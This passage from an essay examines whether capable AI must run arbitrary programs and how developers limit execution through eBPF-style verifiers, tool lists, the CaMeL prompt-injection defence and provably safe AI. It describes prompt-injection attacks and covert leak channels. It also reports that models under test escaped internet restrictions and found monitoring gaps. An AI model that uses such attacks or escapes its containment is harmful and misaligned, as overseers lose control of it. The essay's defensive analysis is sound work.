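Drexler wanted to show that superhuman ability needn't come from a single agent pursuing its own goals, and he describes the general capacity to develop services as "a pool of functionality". He wasn't trying to avoid interpreters, but his design could still reduce the worry about arbitrary programs. Most services, such as the translator, could lack an interpreter. The development services would create new procedures, and people could tell them what they wanted and test the product before using it. If a person had to approve each new service, nothing unfamiliar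 would run without permission, though users might have to wait for approval.

### Whether people are general themselves

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general. They say evolution made people good at what their ancestors needed to survive, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with ordinary chess software.

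Goldfeder and colleagues propose that researchers aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and also learn useful tasks they can't. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. Since time and computing power are limited, Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and they conclude that different AI systems should handle protein folding and laundry folding.

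Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to this view of people in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They argued that the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is obviously true, but say it would hardly matter if it were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

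The two sides mostly describe different properties. A laptop can in principle run any program, but it can't play chess until someone installs a chess program. Likewise, Carlsen could trace a chess program with pencil and paper even if it beat him every game. Evidence that people are specialised in what they do well therefore doesn't show that they can't follow arbitrary rules slowly and badly. The point about finite resources does support the weak form of CSER's claim, because people count as intelligent even though no person has ever run a program without limit.

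The proposal gives little support to the strong form. A system that can learn any task people can do must be able to learn the child's card game and the job of a programmer. Goldfeder and colleagues judge a system by how quickly it learns such tasks, and reading the rules and carrying them out is usually the quickest way. They also allow specialists to be combined into larger systems, which raises the same question as Drexler's services.

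### How complex a general predictor must be

A theorem proved in Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gives some mathematical support to the view that broad ability can't come from one simple method. The theorem is about programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

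The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof resembles Strachey's proof about halting. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor first predicts 0 and afterwards predicts that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and the predictor is wrong every time. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor whose complexity is well below *n* therefore fails on at least one sequence of complexity up to *n*.

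Complexity here measures length, not the ability to run programs. An enormous table of facts is complex but can't execute anything. Legg also defines a predictor as a program that always gives an answer, so even his most powerful predictors are total programs. The theorem gives no reason to think that a capable system must be universal.

It also matters less for practical problems than it first appears to. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th digit can be computed in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all large enough *n*. After seeing *n* digits, it runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It then picks the first program whose output matches the digits so far and predicts that program's next digit. The sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take an enormous number of steps to compute, and are unlikely to come up in practice.

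This short predictor is an interpreter with a step limit, applied to every short program in turn. It shows how much bounded execution can achieve in principle, but it is useless in practice. After only 50 digits it would need about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, or about 160,000 years on a computer running 10¹⁸ steps a second. A practical system has to replace most of that search with knowledge about which patterns are likely, which takes up space. That is a reason to expect useful AI to be large and full of particular knowledge, as both Drexler and LeCun's group would expect, whether or not it has an interpreter.

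Legg also proved a limit on verification. Above some level of complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms, no one can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. This limits proofs of how capable a general learner is, but it doesn't rule out a proof that a particular system will leave the gates of a dam closed.

### Universality by accident

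Engineers who wanted a capable system that couldn't run arbitrary programs would have to avoid giving it that ability by mistake. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who has collected examples of systems that were unintentionally Turing-complete, meaning they could in principle run any program. He concludes that useful systems tend to be Turing-complete unless their designers actively prevent it.

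One of his examples is CSS, the language that sets the colours and layout of web pages. Programmers have used it, together with the HTML that holds a page's content, to run Rule 110, a process that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells, all at the same time. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, given a long enough row. A person has to keep clicking to move the web page from one step to the next, but the clicks involve no decisions.

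The programming language C++ has a feature called templates, which lets programmers write a piece of code once and use it for many types of data. The compiler fills in the details before the program runs. In 1994 Erwin Unruh showed colleagues a program that made the compiler print prime numbers in its error messages. Templates turned out to be a universal programming language within C++. Compilers now limit how deeply templates can nest, which in effect limits how many steps a template program can take.

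These accidents happen because a system only needs to store information without a fixed limit, act differently depending on what it has stored, and repeat its steps to be universal. The child's game does all three with a pile of cards.

The examples exaggerate the danger in one respect, because enthusiasts searched for them and nobody collects the systems that turned out not to be universal. Designers who try to avoid universality can succeed. Bitcoin's scripting language, which sets the conditions for spending coins, has no loops, so every script ends. An accidental interpreter may also be harmless. A style sheet that computes prime numbers, for example, can still only change how a page looks.

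The designers of Bitcoin's language could leave out loops because they chose every instruction. Developers don't choose a large neural network's abilities individually, and *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that they couldn't safely remove them that way either. According to the essay, removing a general system's ability to deceive while keeping its ability to do advanced engineering would be like building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The essay offers this as an illustration and reports no experiment, and some abilities may be easier to separate than these.

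The comparison does hold for following instructions, though. In a recipe, "simmer the sauce until it coats a spoon" is a loop with a condition, and "if it is too thick, add water" is a conditional instruction. Developers could try to train a model to follow such instructions in recipes and refuse them in programs, but the model would have to tell the two apart, and a user could rewrite a program as a recipe to get the model to run it.

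## Limiting what a deployed system may run

Developers can put limits in the software around a model instead of training the model to refuse programs. They can cap the number of steps it takes, restrict the language it writes programs in, give it fewer tools, or control what its results affect.

### Caps on tokens and time

A token limit caps how many steps of a program a model can trace in its own text. Like any step budget, it still allows a harmful program that needs only a few steps.

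A limit on how many tokens the model may generate restricts computation much less once the model has an interpreter, because a few tokens can start a very long run. The 17-character Python line `sum(range(10**9))` adds up a billion numbers. The interpreter and every other tool therefore need their own time limits. The software that runs the model also has to stop anything a program leaves behind, such as a job scheduled for midnight, or the computation will continue after the model has reached its limit.

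Caps on how long a system may run rarely interfere with short, predictable jobs. A customer-service bot that normally answers within thirty seconds loses little from a five-minute limit. But an agent repairing a large piece of software may need 20 test runs or 500, and nobody knows which beforehand. A tight cap will sometimes stop the agent just before it succeeds, and a generous one hardly restricts it.

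### A restricted language: eBPF

Total languages, in which every program stops, are one way to restrict what a model writes. Linux already applies a similar restriction to eBPF, which lets administrators load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for instance to discard unwanted network traffic early. A faulty program there could crash the whole machine or give an intruder control of it, so Linux runs an eBPF program only after a checker, called the verifier, has shown that it stops and uses only the memory it is allowed to.

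The verifier follows the possible paths through a program without running it and keeps a range of possible values for each number. Suppose a table has 16 entries, in positions 0 to 15, and a program looks one up:

```
i = a number from 0 to 255, read from the network
return table[i]
```

The verifier rejects this program because i could be 200, which is outside the table. The programmer can fix it by adding a line before the lookup:

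```
if i > 15: return 0
```

Now i is at most 15 on every path that reaches the table, so the verifier accepts the program.

It also rejects some programs that are perfectly safe:

```
i = a number from 0 to 15, read from the network
j = 15 - i
return table[i + j]
```

Here i + j is always 15. But the verifier mostly keeps a separate range for each number. It finds that i and j each lie between 0 and 15, calculates that their sum could be as high as 30, and rejects the program. The programmer then has to add a check that never triggers. Large programs can also fail verification because the verifier stops after examining a million instructions.

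The verifier originally rejected all loops. Since 2019 it has accepted a loop if it can follow every round to the end within its limit of a million instructions. In 2022 the kernel's developers added a function that repeats a block up to about eight million times without the verifier having to follow each repetition. These loops can be nested. Two nested loops allow about 7 × 10¹³ rounds, which would take nearly 20 hours at a billionth of a second each, and three would take more than 18,000 years. LOOP programs can also take impractically long to finish. In *Kernel Extension Verification Is Untenable* (2023), Jia and colleagues used nested loops to argue that the verifier no longer ensures that programs finish in a reasonable time.

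The verifier has also had bugs. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, the security researcher Manfred Paul took control of a Linux machine through an error in how the verifier calculated ranges. In 2023 a Google testing tool found another error, which made the verifier skip paths it should have checked. Major Linux distributions now, by default, refuse eBPF programs from users without administrator rights. The verifier therefore mostly checks programs from people who already control the machine, instead of making strangers' programs safe to run.

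Even a perfect eBPF verifier would check only whether a program stops and how it uses memory, so a program that discards every message sent to a hospital could pass. A company that made its AI write programs in a language like eBPF would rule out endless loops and many kinds of crash, but it would still need another way to control what the programs did.

### A short list of tools

A model without tools can only produce text. Each tool adds a particular ability, so an assistant with only a calendar and a currency converter can't make payments or delete files. The drawback is that the assistant can't do work that needs a missing tool, such as most programming if it has no interpreter.

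A list of allowed tools can permit more than it appears to. A web browser runs the programs in the pages it opens, and a spreadsheet evaluates formulas that can express complicated procedures. If a developer removes the Python tool but keeps these, the model still has other interpreters.

Computer-use agents, which look at a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard, may have only a handful of tools. But *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a click at given coordinates might log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. An agent that can click and type can also open a programming environment and run any program there, so even with few tools it can do almost anything a person at the same computer could do.

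### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email, a web page or other text that an agent will read. CaMeL is designed to control what outside data can affect.

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. One sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. The other reads the outside text but can't call tools. If a user asks the agent to send Bob the report he requested in a meeting, the plan might look like this:

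```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
name    = ask_reader("Which report does Bob want?", notes)
report  = read_file(name)
send_email(address, report)
```

An interpreter then runs the plan. An order in the notes to delete every file would have no effect, because no line of the plan deletes anything. But if somebody changed Bob's address in the notes, the plan would send the report to the wrong person. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks can catch. A policy might block the email or ask the user to confirm it.

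CaMeL places few limits on what the system can compute. The second model can still work through a procedure in its own text, and the plan is itself a program. But CaMeL does prevent the system from choosing new actions because of something in the outside text. This excludes a good deal of ordinary work, since people often look up instructions and follow them. An agent asked to set up a printer according to the manufacturer's website can't know the steps until it has read the page.

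*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a case in which a task told an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model couldn't see the file, so it wrote a small interpreter into its plan, a loop that could call whichever tool the next instruction required. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, this let an attacker's instructions through, even though the system followed the plan exactly. Restricting the language therefore doesn't prevent a plan from acting as a general executor if the plan can choose tools based on the data it reads.

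### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test such defences on *AgentDojo*, which has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version of their paper gave 67% for CaMeL, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also gives that figure.

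Other researchers have found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that it solved only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system, SecureClaw. The testers had to adapt CaMeL's released code for their set-up, which may have lowered its score. In the reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning on the policy checks blocked every attack but sharply reduced the number of completed tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. The paper reports that its own system, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security without this loss, but other groups have yet to confirm the result.

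These limits also require computing time and upkeep. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which is a lot of work for an organisation with hundreds of tools. If the policies require confirmation too often, users start approving requests without reading them.

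Tallam and Miller also describe a leak that the policies can miss. If a loop contacts an outside server once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the server can learn the number by counting the requests, even though no request contains it. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one. They would also replace CaMeL's Python with a language that has bounded loops and doesn't let programs inspect or rewrite themselves, which would bring it close to a total language.

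*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a successor that doesn't split planning from reading. The agent writes code, and before the code runs, a type checker rejects it if it would use data in a forbidden way. TACIT solved a comparable share of AgentDojo's tasks and blocked every attack except one. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another, which counted as a successful attack.

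Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use, where the planner must write its whole plan without seeing the screen, so the plan has to allow for cookie notices, failed clicks and programs that are already open. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still mislead the model that read the screen and push the agent down an unwanted branch of its own plan. Policies are little help here, because whether a click is harmful depends on what is on the screen.

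### Building capable AI from verifiable parts

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro go further and propose deploying only systems that come with a proof of safety. Their plan relies on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find. A powerful but untrusted AI could search for a useful program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A small, trusted checker would then examine the proof, and the program would run only if the proof passed.

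In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee demonstrated a way to verify network filters, the kind of program that eBPF's predecessor ran. Whoever supplies a filter attaches a proof that it uses memory safely, and the kernel checks the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this method to far more ambitious properties, and to chips that run only code with a valid proof. They also hope that AI tools can extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which would be easier to verify.

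David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues generalized the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call for a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings (the world model), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof. For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power flows through the lines, and the specification might require that no line ever carries more than its rated load. The verifier would then have to prove that the controller meets this requirement in the world model, or at least that the probability of a failure is below some threshold.

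The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to develop languages for writing world models and proofs, AI that could use those languages, and trial applications in areas such as energy.

Under these proposals, the AI that does the searching could be universal, like the railway's timetable search, because only its proven results take effect. They therefore offer a way around the containment proof even if CSER is wrong and superhuman AI has to be universal. The difficulty is that much of what people want from AI may not pass the checker.

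So far, researchers have built components. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), by Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues, describes a program that turns small trained networks into Python code. The program succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. A formally verified controller for a well-understood machine looks achievable with current tools, but a verified general assistant is much further away.

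Andrew Dickson questioned the whole approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that a proof covers only the world model, and that for many serious threats nobody can write an accurate enough model. Proving that a new drug won't hurt a patient, for example, would take a detailed model of the human body and measurements of that patient that no doctor could make. Dickson also doubted that AI would make such proofs much easier soon enough to help.

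His point about modelling is the stronger one. Language models can already help write proofs, but writing them faster doesn't supply missing measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty by accepting world models that cover a range of possibilities and proofs that only bound the probability of harm. That could work for a power grid, because engineers know its physics well. For an AI adviser that talks to millions of people, a cautious model would have to allow for so many possible reactions that the proof might permit the adviser to do very little.

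### Programs that somebody else runs

Removing a model's interpreter doesn't help much if somebody else runs its programs. A chatbot without tools can write a script that a user pastes into a terminal, and together they do what an agent with an interpreter does alone. The user's ability to refuse is a real safeguard, but few people read two hundred lines of code before running them. Even without code, a person can carry out a model's instructions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a reader who follows an instruction that was hidden in a document and repeated in a summary.

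Another AI system can also run the program. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One looked up information in a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database's contents in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Text that the first two agents had handled as untrusted could therefore change the messaging agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, almost any such group of agents loses CaMeL's guarantee if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

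Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In its developers' tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2% against agents with CaMeL installed individually, and none against multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest of the five models. The drop from 0.2% to zero is small in a fixed set of tests, but an attacker who knew about the weakness left by individual installation could target it every time.

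A flaw in ordinary software can let it run arbitrary programs. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could use malicious data to exploit the flaw and run their own code on affected systems. A developer listing the interpreters in a system would probably have left Brotli out, because it is only meant to compress and unpack data. A claim that an AI system can't run arbitrary programs therefore has to cover every program, agent and person that receives its output.

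### What companies do

AI companies mostly sell the opposite of what the strong form of CSER's claim describes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all run code, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex can work directly on a customer's computer. The companies limit execution with sandboxes, permission requests and monitoring, but they keep the interpreter because much of the products' value depends on it.

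In July and September 2026, models that OpenAI was testing or training got past their internet restrictions and reached outside systems. After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed its other workloads one by one. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from their scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

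OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays", but gives few figures. It estimates that monitoring a model's use takes about 20% as much computing power as the use itself. The new rules require stronger isolation for software that runs a model's code and for software that a model's output could compromise, as in cases like Brotli's.

The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means using a trained model. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, the date of the incident that led OpenAI to stop one training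 run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so tool use may have been paused for less than 11 days.

OpenAI hasn't published the financial cost of the September pause. IANS reports that it abandoned training the model involved. The company also used what Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* calls a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents attack its own defences. It held back a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow down releases.

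When OpenAI resumed training, its models could still run code. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they can use browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, but only offline, with stored web pages in place of live ones. OpenAI thus chose to limit what its models' programs could affect. This one company's decision doesn't show that capable models couldn't be trained without running code, but OpenAI had strong reasons to restrict execution and still judged it more acceptable to remove internet access.

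Isolation of this kind is hard to get right. OpenAI had left a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and its agents found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to Business Standard. The company says it fixed the weaknesses and that none offered an easy way to reach the internet unnoticed. In a separate review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

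Products released to customers follow different rules. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes its research settings from those in which people use released models. The company said it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests that the September pause didn't affect customers. As a model moves from training to release, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. The strictest limits therefore apply to models that the public can't yet use, while released agents can run code and browse the live web.
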